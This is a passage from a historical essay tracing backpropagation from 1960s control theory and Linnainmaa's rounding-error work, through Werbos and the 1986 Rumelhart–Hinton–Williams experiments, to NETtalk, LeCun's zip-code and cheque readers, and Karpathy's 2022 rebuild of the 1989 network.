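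The principle holds for calculations with a single result. If a program has m results and the user wants the slopes of all of them, the computation required can grow in proportion to m. Training a network avoids this growth because the loss is one number, however many outputs the network has.

The backward pass uses the values from the forward pass in reverse order, so the program has to store them or compute them again. Storing them takes little extra memory for the yardstick network, where each image has 784 inputs and produces 310 unit outputs, while more than 238,000 weights have to be in memory anyway. But for a simulation with thousands of time steps, storing everything takes memory in proportion to the length of the run. In the early 1970s, the physicist Charles Bennett and a group around the Soviet researcher Ostrovskii suggested a compromise now called checkpointing, in which the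 program saves its state at a few points and recomputes the stretches in between. If the checkpoints are well arranged, the extra memory and the extra work both grow only with the logarithm of the run's length.

### Flight paths, chemical plants and rounding errors

Control theory is the branch of engineering concerned with how to steer a system at the least cost. In a car, for example, the state at any moment is the position and speed, and the control is the pressure on the accelerator. The journey can be divided into stages, so that the state at each stage depends on the state and control at the stage before. The total cost J might combine the fuel used with the distance by which the car misses its destination. To improve the whole sequence of controls, an engineer needs the slope of J with respect to each one.

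Let λₖ be the slope of J with respect to the state at stage k. At the last stage it follows directly from the miss distance. At every earlier stage,

λₖ = λₖ₊₁ × (slope of the next state with respect to this one) + (slope of this stage's own cost)

and λₖ₊₁ times the slope of the next state with respect to the control gives what the engineer is after, apart from the control's own cost in fuel. The equations have to run backwards from the end of the journey. A layered network fits the same description if the outputs of a layer are the state and the weights leading to the next layer are the controls. Liu concludes that control theory leads almost inevitably to backpropagation.

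Henry Kelley published a version of this method for flight paths in 1960, and Arthur Bryson and Stuart Dreyfus developed it over the next few years. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, treats their work only as a precursor. In his reading, they passed slopes from each stage to the one before by multiplying full tables of derivatives, without handling links that skip a stage, like the one from u₂ to u₄ above, or saving work where most of a table's entries are zero. Schmidhuber has a stake in several disputes over credit in this field, but the technical difference is real. It matters little for the networks of the 1960s, though, because in a multilayer perceptron no connection skips a layer and few entries are zero, so the control engineers' recursion would have trained one without changes.

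Other engineers arrived at the backward method in the 1960s. Griewank reports that Ostrovskii used it on models of chemical processes about 1965, and that Hachtel and colleagues used it to optimise electronic circuits.

Seppo Linnainmaa found the general form of backpropagation, which applies to any graph of computational steps, while working on a different problem. He was in the first computer science class at the University of Helsinki. The university had a small IBM computer, but for heavy jobs its users had to go to a computing centre in Copenhagen that had an IBM 7094. Linnainmaa told Griewank that the idea came to him in a Copenhagen park on a sunny afternoon in 1970.

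Linnainmaa wanted to know how rounding errors build up. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so every step of a long calculation adds a small error, δᵢ. The error in the final result is approximately the sum of gᵢ × δᵢ over all steps, where gᵢ is the slope of the result with respect to the value computed at step i. In the worked example, an error of 0.001 in the output of hidden unit 1 would shift the loss by about −0.003, because its g is −2.924. Bounding the error therefore requires the slope for every intermediate value, and the backward recursion computes them all at once. Linnainmaa was interested in all of these slopes, whereas training a neural network uses them only to compute the slopes for the weights.

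Linnainmaa described the method in his 1970 master's thesis, in Finnish, and in an English paper in 1976. He did not present it as an efficient way to compute gradients, and Griewank says it got little response until he telephoned Linnainmaa from Argonne in the late 1980s. Liu found that, of Linnainmaa's English papers from the 1970s, only the 1976 one had more than a handful of citations before 2000.

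### Werbos at Harvard

Paul Werbos was the first of these people to say he wanted the method for neural networks. He was a graduate student in applied mathematics at Harvard, and his main interest was a mathematical model of intelligence. In an interview, Mind Matters' *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021), he recalled starting with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act to reach goals. He then saw that such a system needed a part that learns how the world works, and backpropagation was his way of training that part.

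Paul Werbos said he got the idea for backpropagation from Freud. Freud proposed that if A causes B, an association forms from A to B, and an emotional charge on B then flows back to A in proportion to the strength of that association. Replacing the charges with slopes gives the term gᵢ × dᵢⱼ.

Most of the account of what happened next comes from interviews Werbos gave about twenty years later. Around 1971 he offered to write up his method for multilayer perceptrons as the project for a computer course. Yu-Chi Ho, who taught control theory and had recently written a textbook with Bryson, told him that he would have to prove some theorems first. Ho's response looks strange because the textbook contained a closely related recursion, but he may have been reacting mainly to the last-minute change of project, since Werbos had spent the previous three months of the course on something else.

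Werbos presented a thesis proposal in 1972. The committee found it too complicated and told him to find an established scientist to vouch for it. Stephen Grossberg, one of the few people still building mathematical models of nerve networks, told him the work was either wrong or already done. The neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin objected to the notion that brains have motives and purposes.

Werbos told Olazaran that he also went to Minsky, in 1970 or 1971. He explained that the trick was to use differentiable units, and he brought recordings of nerve signals. They showed cells firing in volleys whose strength varied continuously, so smooth units were arguably truer to biology than on/off ones. Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron produced ones and zeros, and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise. Werbos said he had also presented the method as a way around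 the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, which probably made Minsky less receptive, since he had co-written the book.

Minsky confirmed the main part of the story. When Olazaran asked him about funding in the 1960s, he brought up Werbos unprompted and called the idea trivial and impractical.

Werbos then cut his proposal down to a twenty-page paper on training a multilayer perceptron whose units had piecewise-linear responses. The committee now said that the method would obviously work but was too simple for a Harvard doctorate. His funding had stopped by then, and he remembers spending three months in a cheap room in Roxbury, living on soybean and chicken-neck soup.

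The political scientist Karl Deutsch rescued him with an application that the committee would accept. Deutsch had a model of how minorities assimilate into a national culture, and a line of his graduate students had failed to make it fit real data. In its simplest form,

A(t+1) = k₁A(t) + k₂U(t)
and U(t+1) = k₃U(t)

where A is the number of people assimilated in year t and U the number not yet assimilated. Ordinary regression can find the three constants. But Werbos (1974), in *Beyond Regression*, argued that a small minority feels more pressure to assimilate than a large one, so that k₂ should depend on (A − U)/(A + U) raised to some unknown power. No formula gives the best value of that power, and a program has to approach it by gradient descent.

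In 1974, social scientists who wanted to fit such a model with one popular software package had to write their own programs for the derivatives. They could instead change each constant slightly and recompute, but Werbos pointed out that this could multiply the computation many times over. His alternative, which he called dynamic feedback, broke the formula into a table of 13 lines, each a single operation on earlier lines, and worked back from the last line to the first. He noted that this took about as much computation as the prediction itself, however many constants the model had. He proved the recursion by induction and extended it to models with memory by joining the tables for successive years into one long table.

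Werbos wrote little about neural networks in his thesis. He mentioned model neurons as one kind of operation that a table could contain, and suggested that his algorithms might help people understand the brain.

Its results gave mixed support for backpropagation. One of his statistical methods roughly halved the errors of long-term forecasts, but he fitted those models with special programs that exploited their simplicity, not with dynamic feedback. He used dynamic feedback to fit another kind of model, which beat ordinary regression by only about 10% on real data. He also reported great difficulty in getting plain gradient descent to converge until he gave each constant its own step size. Both results come from small models with short data series, so they are weak evidence of what the method could do for a network.

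After his doctorate, Werbos worked for the US government. He described dynamic feedback in a 1978 paper, but the appendix explaining how to do it was cut because of a page limit. At the Department of Energy he applied the method to a model of the natural gas market, and Werbos (1988) reports that he checked the conclusions by changing the model's inputs one at a time. The department did not let him publish that work for several years.

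Werbos finally proposed the method for neural networks in print in a conference paper, *Applications of advances in nonlinear sensitivity analysis* (1982). It listed artificial intelligence and neuron modelling among the uses of a family of algorithms for finding derivatives with as little computation as possible. He argued for differentiable units, again citing the volleys as evidence. He also compared his method with an unpublished learning machine of Minsky's, which had estimated one derivative per cycle by brute force. His own method computed all N derivatives in one cycle, making it N times as efficient. Readers who wanted the derivations had to write to the Department of Energy.

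### Could a computer of 1970 have done it?

Minsky told Olazaran, in an interview published in 1991, that computers in 1970 were "perhaps too slow and expensive" for backpropagation. He added that the method typically takes 100,000 repetitions and that gradient descent usually gets stuck. Papert, his co-author, disagreed about the hardware. He wrote in 1988 that the celebrated demonstrations of the 1980s "could have been done in 1970 with ease", and he told Olazaran that they would have been possible even in the 1960s.

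The IBM 7094 is a fair test case because it was already old by 1970 and was the machine Linnainmaa had for heavy work. IBM rated it at 250,000 additions or 100,000 multiplications a second, which comes to about 70,000 multiply-adds a second. The table assumes that it kept up this rate and that each weight takes three multiply-adds per example.

| Training job | Multiply-adds | Time on an IBM 7094 |
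|---|---|---|
| XOR network with 9 weights, 100,000 passes over 4 examples | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 3 minutes |
| Network with 20,000 weights, 100 passes over 1,000 examples | 6 × 10⁹ | 1 day |
| Yardstick network, 1 pass over 60,000 images | 4.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1 week |
| Yardstick network, 20 passes | 8.6 × 10¹¹ | 20 weeks |

Computing the sigmoids might double the first figure, and fetching data from tape would increase the others. The yardstick network also would not fit in the 7094's main memory, which held 32,768 numbers, about a seventh as many as the network has weights. The Control Data 7600, the fastest computer on sale in 1970, ran real programs at perhaps ten million operations a second and could have finished one yardstick pass in under three hours, but only a few large laboratories owned one.

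Papert was right about small demonstrations, since the hundred thousand repetitions that Minsky objected to would have taken minutes on a problem the size of XOR. But Minsky was right about the larger problems that a post office or a bank would have paid to solve.

The price of computing supports Minsky's position better than its speed does. Schmidhuber estimates that computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985. A researcher in 1985 could therefore have afforded a thousand day-long jobs with 20,000 weights for the 1970 price of one, and could have learned by trial and error. Werbos recalled that computer hours were so scarce at Harvard that he took computer courses partly to get them.

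Still, scarce computer time ought to have made backpropagation more attractive. On the 7094, the yardstick network would have needed more than nine days to find the slopes for a single image by finite differences, and about ten seconds with the backward pass. Werbos wrote in the thesis that better forecasting methods would not be economically feasible without cheaper algorithms, and he ran his on computer time that ARPA paid for. In his accounts of the meetings with Minsky and the committee, no one objects that the computers are too slow. They told him that neurons are on/off switches, that the mathematics was unproven, and finally that it was too easy.

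In the spring of 1975 Werbos visited Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, and lent him a copy of the thesis. It soon disappeared under other papers on Kanal's desk. Kanal later wondered whether he would have read it if the title had mentioned multilayer neural networks, or whether he was by then too unsympathetic to the subject for that to matter.

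## Backpropagation becomes known, 1982–1986, and the dispute over credit

In 1982 David Rumelhart, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, worked out backpropagation again without having heard of Werbos. He had become curious about neural networks after a conference in June 1979 and decided to give the subject five years. Liu, drawing on interviews the researchers gave in the 1990s, reports that Rumelhart set aside six months to go through the literature with the psychologist James McClelland and with Geoffrey Hinton, who was coming to San Diego as a postdoctoral researcher. Rumelhart had read *Perceptrons*, and he concluded that interest in neural networks would revive if somebody found a general way to train one that could compute XOR.

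### Extending Widrow and Hoff's rule

Rumelhart started from Widrow and Hoff's one-layer rule, which he called the delta rule because he wrote δ for the error, the correct answer minus the unit's weighted sum. His idea was to pretend that the hidden units were linear too, work out the derivatives on that assumption, and then put sigmoids in. In a linear network a small change in one unit reaches the next in proportion to the weight between them, so the error can travel back in the same proportion. A sigmoid only adds a factor for its own slope. This gives

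- for every weight, change = η × δ × (output of the unit below)
- for an output unit, δ = (t − o) × f′(s)
- for a hidden unit, δ = f′(s) × the sum of δₖwₖ over all units k that it feeds

where t is the correct output, o the actual one, s the unit's weighted sum and f′(s) the slope of the activation function at that sum. With linear units f′ is 1, and the second line turns back into Widrow and Hoff's rule. Rumelhart called the whole thing the generalized delta rule. Apart from the sign and a constant factor, δ is the slope that Linnainmaa's and Werbos's recursions compute. Liu remarks that Rumelhart got to gradient descent almost by accident, since he was not thinking about gradients.

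### Why Hinton turned it down

When Rumelhart showed him the method, Hinton argued that it would not work. He took one argument from Rosenblatt's book. If two hidden units start with identical weights, they produce identical outputs and receive identical error signals, so they change identically and remain copies of each other. Small random starting weights prevent this. Hinton then argued that gradient descent would get stuck in local minima, so the method wasn't worth investigating. He did try it once, hoping that a disturbed network would relearn its old task unusually fast, but it didn't, and he lost interest.

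He also much preferred a rival method, the Boltzmann machine, which he developed with the biophysicist Terrence Sejnowski. It is a network of on/off units that switch at random, with probabilities that depend on their inputs. Its learning rule compares how often two connected units are on together when the correct answer is present and when the network runs freely. The rule needs no backward pass, and Hinton still thought in 1995 that it was the nicest piece of theory he would ever do. But a program can only estimate the two frequencies from samples, and the difference between two noisy estimates is even noisier, so learning was very slow. After more than a year of work, Hinton also found that Boltzmann machines got trapped in local minima as their weights grew, a problem he had expected backpropagation to have. Sejnowski had meanwhile tried Rumelhart's method and found it about ten times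 faster.

Even Rumelhart neglected backpropagation. He took slides for two talks to a meeting in Pittsburgh in 1983 and gave the one on a different learning method instead of the one on backpropagation. In their model of how children learn past tenses, he and McClelland avoided hidden layers by designing better input features by hand.

Hinton came back to backpropagation in what he called a moment of desperation. He asked his research group for a volunteer to program it, and they all refused, saying that neurons send each other bits, not real numbers. Minsky had made much the same objection to Werbos more than ten years earlier. Hinton wrote the program himself in a weekend.

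Hinton's first test was the 8-3-8 encoder. One of eight input units is on, and the network must turn on the matching output unit, but the signal has to pass through three hidden units. Three on/off units have exactly eight combinations, so Hinton expected to see a binary code. He found no such code in the hidden units and concluded that backpropagation was not that good after all. Then he saw that the error was zero. The hidden units could also take values between on and off, and the network had used them.

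### The 1986 experiments

*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, gave the full account of the method. It came out as a technical report in September 1985 and then as a late addition to *Parallel Distributed Processing*, their group's two-volume book of 1986. Their four-page version, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, appeared in *Nature* in October 1986. The table lists four of the experiments. The weight counts include biases, and the last column estimates the training time on the IBM 7094, the machine Linnainmaa used, assuming three multiply-adds per weight and 70,000 multiply-adds a second.

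| Task | Units, input to output | Weights | Examples | Passes | IBM 7094 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 2, 1, 1 (inputs also feed the output) | 7 | 4 | 558 | under 1 second |
| Parity of four inputs | 4, 4, 1 | 25 | 16 | 2,825 | 50 seconds |
| Mirror symmetry | 6, 2, 1 | 17 | 64 | 1,425 | 1 minute |
| Family trees | 36, 12, 12, 6, 24 | 630 | 100 | 1,500 | just over 1 hour |

Computing the sigmoids would lengthen the first three times, perhaps doubling them. Papert was right that researchers could have run these demonstrations in 1970.

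The symmetry network had to report whether a row of six on/off inputs reads the same from both ends. In each of its two hidden units, the weights of mirror-image inputs were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern summed to zero and a negative bias kept the unit off. The three weight sizes were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which gave each of the eight possible halves a different total, so only its mirror image could cancel it. The two hidden units had the same weights with opposite signs, so any asymmetrical pattern switched one of them on. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that they had not thought of a solution this elegant themselves.

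They had not foreseen the parity solution either. Its hidden units in effect counted the inputs that were on, and the output unit alternately added and subtracted the hidden units' signals. Every hidden unit received all the inputs, and Minsky and Papert had proved that at least one must.

The family-tree network learned facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each and the same structure. Each fact had the form "Colin has an aunt, Margaret". The network received a person and a relationship and had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not indicate who was Italian or who was a grandparent. Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts. After training, one of the six hidden units that received the person's name mainly separated English from Italian, another coded the generation, and another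 the branch of the family. Most of the six did not code nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart produced nearly the same pattern of activity across them. The network also answered the remaining four facts correctly, though this was a very small test.

In a more geometrical task, the network had to tell a T from a C, each made of five squares, at any position and in any of four orientations. Each hidden unit received input from a 3 × 3 patch of the picture, and the program forced all the hidden units to use the same weights, so what the network learned in one place applied everywhere. Training took 5,000 to 10,000 passes through the eight patterns. The network found different detectors in different runs. The most common one switched a hidden unit off wherever the letter touched its patch. This distinguished the letters because a C is more compact and turns off 20 units,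 while a T turns off 21.

Before 1986, hidden units had mostly computed features that a person had designed or that random wiring produced. Werbos had shown that the backward pass yields correct slopes, but his thesis did not include a trained neural network. Experiments in 1986 gave new evidence that gradient descent on the final error alone could lead hidden units to features that made sense, including some the experimenters had not thought of.

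### NETtalk

The tasks in the table are toy problems, but Sejnowski, by then at Johns Hopkins University, and Charles Rosenberg of Princeton tried the method on a real one. Their paper *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987) described NETtalk, a network that turned spelling into speech sounds. It took seven letters at a time as input and produced the sound of the middle one. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries, or 203 in all. These fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. The output units described the sound by features such as "nasal" or "voiced" and marked stress and syllables. A commercial speech synthesizer, with its own pronunciation rules bypassed, read the results aloud.

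The published total of 18,629 weights equals 203 × 80 + 80 × 26 plus one threshold for every unit. It apparently includes 203 thresholds on the input units, which do not need them.

NETtalk was trained on 1,024 words of a first-grade child's recorded speech. At first its output sounded like babbling, with one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants. After ten passes through the words, listeners could understand it. After 50 passes it got 95% of the sounds right, and 78% of the sounds in the next 439 words from the same child, which it had not trained on. If the errors fell independently, a network with 95% of its sounds right would pronounce a five-letter word perfectly about 77% of the time.

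Sejnowski and Rosenberg tested how much the hidden layer contributed, using the 1,000 most common English words. The network reached 82% with no hidden units and 98% with 120. A single layer, which Widrow could have trained in 1960, therefore accounted for most of the accuracy, and the hidden layer removed most of the remaining errors. The network with 120 hidden units then scored 77% on a dictionary of 20,012 words before any further training, and 90% after five passes through it.

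The network could not have achieved this result by memorising. Random damage to the weights showed that each needed only about four bits of precision, so the standard network held about 80,000 bits, compared with nearly 2,000,000 for the dictionary. Sejnowski recalled people telling him that a network with so many weights would fit its training words and fail on others.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg also found that the hidden units were organised. They averaged the units' activity for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, and grouped the pairings that produced similar activity. Vowels and consonants separated completely. Three networks with different random starting weights ended up with completely different weights but nearly the same grouping. The output features, which the experimenters had chosen, already distinguished vowels from consonants, so the network did not discover that division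 from spelling alone. The finer groupings within each class are better evidence that the network discovered structure itself.

A VAX-11/780 trained a 10,000-weight network at about two letters a second, or roughly 60,000 multiply-adds a second. At that rate, NETtalk's standard network would have needed about three days for its 50 passes through the child's speech, assuming five characters to a word. The IBM 7094 was about as fast, and its memory was just big enough for the weights, so neither speed nor memory ruled out NETtalk in 1970. But the transcriptions came from a 1974 book, and few people in 1970 could have paid for days of 7094 time to test a doubtful idea. By 1986 a university laboratory could afford days of VAX time. Warp, the ten-processor machine at Carnegie Mellon, could have done the same training in about five minutes.

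### Slow, stuck and unable to grow

Everybody agreed that backpropagation was slow. Rumelhart and colleagues sped it up by adding momentum, which means that each weight change includes a fraction α of the previous one:

new change = −η × (slope of the loss) + α × (previous change)

With α at 0.9, their usual value, the steps along a steady slope build up to ten times the size they would be without momentum, while changes that keep reversing direction largely cancel. Adding hidden units also sped up learning. Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, found that XOR took about 245 presentations on average with two hidden units and about 120 with 32. Kolen and Pollack later showed that training time also varied greatly with the size of the random starting weights, so a single figure such as 558 passes is a poor guide to the next run.

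The group had trained XOR networks hundreds of times and got stuck in a local minimum only twice. Both times the network gave the right answer for two of the patterns and 0.5 for the others, and more training only made its weights larger. When networks with two hidden units, the fewest possible, were trained to add two-bit numbers, about half the runs failed, and the network gave 4 as the sum of 3 and 3. Adding one hidden unit prevented this every time. Rumelhart and colleagues suggested that extra connections add dimensions to the space of weights, which provide paths around the barriers. This was a conjecture from small networks, but experience with larger ones supported it. By 1998 LeCun and colleagues treated it as established that harmful local minima were rare.

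The group also told Minsky and Papert that it had answered the challenge in *Perceptrons*, where the two had guessed that extending the perceptron to many layers would be sterile. Minsky and Papert disagreed. In 1988 they reissued the book with a new prologue and epilogue because, according to Liu, they felt that people had missed its lesson and that history was repeating itself. That same year, in the essay *One AI or Many?*, now on the Daily Papert website, Papert retold the connectionists' version of events as a fairy tale. Neural networks were Snow White, and the heart that he and Minsky had shown the world as proof of her death had come from a pig.

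In the epilogue, Minsky and Papert wrote that backpropagation was "merely a particular way to compute a gradient" and did not overcome the basic limitations of hill-climbing. They suspected that replacing thresholds with smooth curves had a large and avoidable drawback, and that a better method would calculate how far each weight had to move to carry a unit's sum across its threshold. MADALINE had worked in roughly this way, but Widrow's group had never got it to train two layers. Minsky and Papert also did not believe that results on small problems would carry over to large ones.

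The 1986 experiments gave them some support. XOR, which is parity with two inputs, took 558 passes through 4 patterns, or 2,232 presentations. Parity with four inputs took 2,825 passes through 16 patterns, or 45,200 presentations, about twenty times as many, though the two networks were wired slightly differently. The symmetry solution also scales badly, because each further pair of inputs doubles the largest weight. With 40 inputs, a network built the same way would need one weight more than 500,000 times as large as another.

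I think Minsky and Papert overestimated how much most useful problems resemble parity. Changing one letter of a word usually leaves most of its sounds alone, whereas changing one input of a parity problem always reverses the answer. NETtalk had a thousand times as many weights as the symmetry network, but it learned in 50 passes instead of 1,425. Minsky and Papert's doubts about depth lasted longer, since networks with many hidden layers stayed hard to train into the 2000s.

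### Who deserves the credit?

Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued for more than a decade that the earlier inventors deserve recognition. *Who invented backpropagation?* (Schmidhuber, 2014) credits Linnainmaa with the efficient method for arbitrary networks in 1970, Werbos with its first application to neural networks in the early 1980s, and the 1986 paper with helping to make it popular. Schmidhuber rejects the objection that backpropagation is only the chain rule, which Leibniz had in 1676. He argues that it is the efficient way of applying the chain rule to a large network, and that there are many inefficient ways.

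He also disputes that learned features were new in 1986. He says that in the late 1960s Amari and his student Saito trained a five-layer network with two adjustable layers, and that it learned internal representations that let it separate classes a single layer could not. If so, Amari has a claim to the demonstration as well as the idea, though on a very small scale.

The *Nature* paper had four references: Rosenblatt, *Perceptrons*, a 1985 paper by Yann LeCun, and the group's own chapter. It credited LeCun and David Parker with independently discovering variants, but did not mention Linnainmaa, Werbos or Amari. Rumelhart said in 1995 that he had not known of Werbos's work. He counted at least three independent discoveries and accepted that Amari's was probably another, but said that Amari "didn't do anything with it". He conceded that the group should perhaps have searched harder for earlier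 work. Nothing in the record contradicts his account of a rediscovery, and a psychologist would not have looked in Linnainmaa's Finnish thesis or Werbos's thesis on political forecasting.

Hinton replied on Reddit in 2020, after he had won the Honda Prize for his work on deep learning and Schmidhuber had published a 6,300-word critique of the citation. According to Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?*, Hinton wrote that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, that Rumelhart had invented it independently long after people in other fields, and that press reports crediting Hinton were "completely wrong". He claimed only to have shown clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations, which he said had made it popular. Schmidhuber had argued in 2015 that a populariser should get credit for popularising, and that anyone who reinvents a method must say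 so on learning of the original. Hinton's post meets that standard, but thirty-four years late, and the two men now disagree less about backpropagation than the tone of their quarrel suggests.

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, awarded to Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield, reopened the dispute over credit. The artibrains online course page *Learning by Backpropagating Errors* calls backpropagation central to the award, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences based Hinton's share mainly on the Boltzmann machine, the method he had always preferred. Much of the complaint therefore concerned work other than backpropagation. Schmidhuber had long argued that Amari published the learning version of Hopfield's 1982 network ten years before Hopfield did, and after the announcement he accused both laureates of plagiarism. Other critics questioned whether the work was physics. In June 2026 Schmidhuber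 published an essay that, according to akmaier's newsletter piece *Five Months in Munich*, gathers his older claims that most of the components of current AI systems go back to his own group's work in 1991.

Priority for backpropagation belongs to researchers of the 1960s and 1970s, and Linnainmaa was first with the general algorithm. Liu instead calls Werbos the originator, because Werbos had the method early and, in Liu's view, neural-network researchers took it up from him. The second reason is doubtful, because Rumelhart had not heard of Werbos.

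The influence of the 1986 group is much easier to trace. Sejnowski learned the method from Rumelhart in person. By 1987 he and Rosenberg could list other people's applications of it to speech recognition, data compression and backgammon. Widrow, who had given up in the 1960s on training two layers, resumed writing papers on neural networks as soon as he heard about the method.

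## Zip-code recognition and the neural chips of the 1990s

In the T-and-C task of 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made every hidden unit apply the same nine weights to its own patch of the picture. Three years later, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey used shared weights in most of a network that they trained to read handwritten zip codes from real envelopes. LeCun had spent a year with Hinton in Toronto before joining Bell Labs in 1988. Members of the group also designed chips to run such networks, at a time when companies including Intel and Siemens hoped to sell neural hardware.

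### Sharing weights across an image

A convolution slides a small table of weights, the kernel, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. For example, sliding the kernel (−1, 1) along a row of five pixels, 0 0 1 1 0, gives 0, 1, 0, −1. The 1 marks where the bright patch begins and the −1 where it ends. If the patch moves one pixel to the left, both marks move with it.

In a convolutional network, each of these sums, plus a bias, goes through the activation function and becomes the output of one hidden unit. The units that share a kernel form a feature map, which records where in the image one feature occurs. A layer usually has several maps, each with its own kernel.

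Training a network with shared weights takes one change to backpropagation. The program computes the slope for every connection as if each had its own weight, then adds the slopes of all the connections that share a weight.

Kunihiko Fukushima, a Japanese engineer, had built a network along these lines around 1980. His neocognitron alternated layers that detected features with layers that blurred the result, so that a feature's exact position mattered less. The idea came from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the cat's visual system, where some cells respond to a line in one place and others to a line anywhere in a small region. The neocognitron's layers learned without being told the right answers. In their 1998 review of digit recognition, LeCun and colleagues wrote that no procedure for training the whole network towards a correct output had been available when Fukushima built it.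 Linnainmaa's and Amari's methods already existed, but hardly anyone working on neural networks in 1980 knew of them.

The first hidden layer of the Bell Labs zip-code network has 768 units, arranged as 12 feature maps of 8 × 8, and reads an image of 16 × 16 pixels. Each unit receives a 5 × 5 patch, and neighbouring units' patches lie two pixels apart. The table compares the number of connections and weights, including biases, in this layer with the numbers for two other ways of wiring it that need more weights.

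| Wiring of the 768 units | Connections | Adjustable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit receives all 256 pixels | 197,376 | 197,376 |
| Every unit receives its own 5 × 5 patch | 19,968 | 19,968 |
| The same patches, with one kernel per map | 19,968 | 1,068 |

Connecting each unit to only a small patch of its input cuts the arithmetic tenfold. Weight sharing doesn't reduce the number of multiply-adds, since every connection still requires its own multiplication, but it cuts the number of adjustable weights by a further factor of 19. The main benefit is that a network with fewer weights needs fewer training examples to work on new images.

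It also supplies knowledge that the network would otherwise have to learn from the data. An ordinary multilayer perceptron would learn just as well if somebody shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, because nothing in its wiring indicates which pixels are neighbours. It has to learn the same detector separately for each position to recognise a stroke anywhere in the image.

### Three days on a workstation

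LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, used 9,298 digits from mail handled by the post office in Buffalo, New York. Postal Service contractors had already found the zip codes on the envelopes and separated them into single digits, a task the group considered very hard in itself. The researchers shrank each digit to 16 × 16 pixels, trained their network on 7,291 and kept 2,007 for testing.

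The second layer had 12 maps of 4 × 4 units, each combining patches from eight of the first layer's maps. It was followed by 30 ordinary hidden units and ten outputs. The zip-code network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 weights. The researchers updated the weights after every digit because they had found this much faster than averaging over the whole training set before each update, especially when the examples resemble one another.

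Training took 23 passes and three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation. The network got 0.14% of the training digits and 5.0% of the test digits wrong. It would have had to hand 12.1% of the test digits to a person to get no more than 1% of the rest wrong, which is a more useful measure for a post office. The group also trained a fully connected network with 40 hidden units and 10,690 weights, slightly more than the convolutional network had. It got 8.1% of the test digits wrong. It also did worse on the training digits, at 1.6%, so memorisation wasn't its only problem. The convolutional network used each weight about six times and got better results from about the same number of weights.

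The group thought three days of training was short. Alex Waibel had trained a speech network with about 18,000 connections for 18 days on a small supercomputer, and had proposed building bigger networks from separately trained pieces to avoid such long training times.

Training took about 174,000 multiply-adds per digit, not counting the weight updates, or 2.9 × 10¹⁰ over 23 passes through the training set. Over three days, that averages a little over 110,000 a second, though the Sun workstation did somewhat more because the group's training method also estimated curvature. The IBM 7094 that Linnainmaa used would have needed about five days. Its memory could have held the weights, but the images would have had to be read from tape. Speed alone would therefore not have ruled out the zip-code network in 1970. The advantages Bell Labs had in 1989 were a workstation it could keep busy for days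 and thousands of labelled digits that someone else had paid to extract.

In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) soon reduced the number of weights further, using a pruning technique called Optimal Brain Damage to get from an earlier design to one with a quarter of the weights. The new network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 weights, and it placed an averaging layer after each layer of feature detectors, as Fukushima had. Its error rate was 3.4% on a test set that included printed digits. All the mistakes were on handwritten digits, where the error rate was therefore about 4.6%. The researchers traced about half of the errors to faulty segmentation and another quarter to wrong labels, and some of the remaining digits were ambiguous even to people, which left little room for a better network to improve on these digits.

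### Reading cheques

Reading cheques by machine poses the same kind of problem, with more money at stake. According to the 1998 review, banks considered automatic reading worth paying for once a machine could read half the cheques with less than 1% error and pass the rest to human operators.

The Bell Labs reader first picked out the parts of the cheque that might contain the amount in figures. It cut each candidate into pieces in many ways, because handwritten digits touch and no single way of cutting them is reliable. LeNet-5, the larger convolutional network described earlier, scored every piece as one of 95 characters or as rubbish. The program then chose the best-scoring sequence that formed a valid amount. On 646 machine-printed business cheques it read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. The group's previous system had rejected 31% at the same error rate. LeCun and colleagues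 attributed the gain to a larger network, more training data and better use of the rules for what an amount can look like.

NCR built the program into its cheque-reading machines, and banks in the United States began using them in June 1996. The 1998 review gives the volume as millions of cheques a month in one passage and millions a day in another. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes the journalist Cade Metz, who wrote that LeCun's system at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the country. Even the lowest of these figures would make it a substantial commercial product.

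### The 1989 network on a 2022 laptop

Andrej Karpathy (2022), who had led the computer-vision team at Tesla, rebuilt the first zip-code network and trained it on the processor of a MacBook Air. Training took 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than on the Sun. An Nvidia A100, one of the most powerful chips of its day, was slower than the laptop because the network is tiny and training on one digit at a time leaves nearly all of a large chip idle. He guessed that processing the digits in one large batch could make training on the A100 another hundred times faster.

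The original digits appear to be lost, so Karpathy shrank MNIST digits to 16 × 16 and drew the same numbers for training and testing. He had to guess at some details, such as the size of the random starting weights and the exact wiring between the first two layers. His version got 4.09% of the test digits wrong, against 5.0% in 1989. Then he added techniques that researchers had adopted since, one after another, while leaving the size of the network alone:

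| Training digits | What Karpathy changed | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 7,291 | Nothing: the 1989 recipe, 23 passes | 4.09% |
| 7,291 | A loss designed for choosing between classes | 4.38% |
| 7,291 | Also AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | 3.59% |
| 7,291 | Also images shifted by up to one pixel, 60 passes | 2.19% |
| 7,291 | Also dropout and ReLUs, 80 passes | 1.59% |
| 50,000 | More data only: the 1989 recipe, 100 passes | 2.74% |
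| 50,000 | More data and all the techniques | 1.25% |

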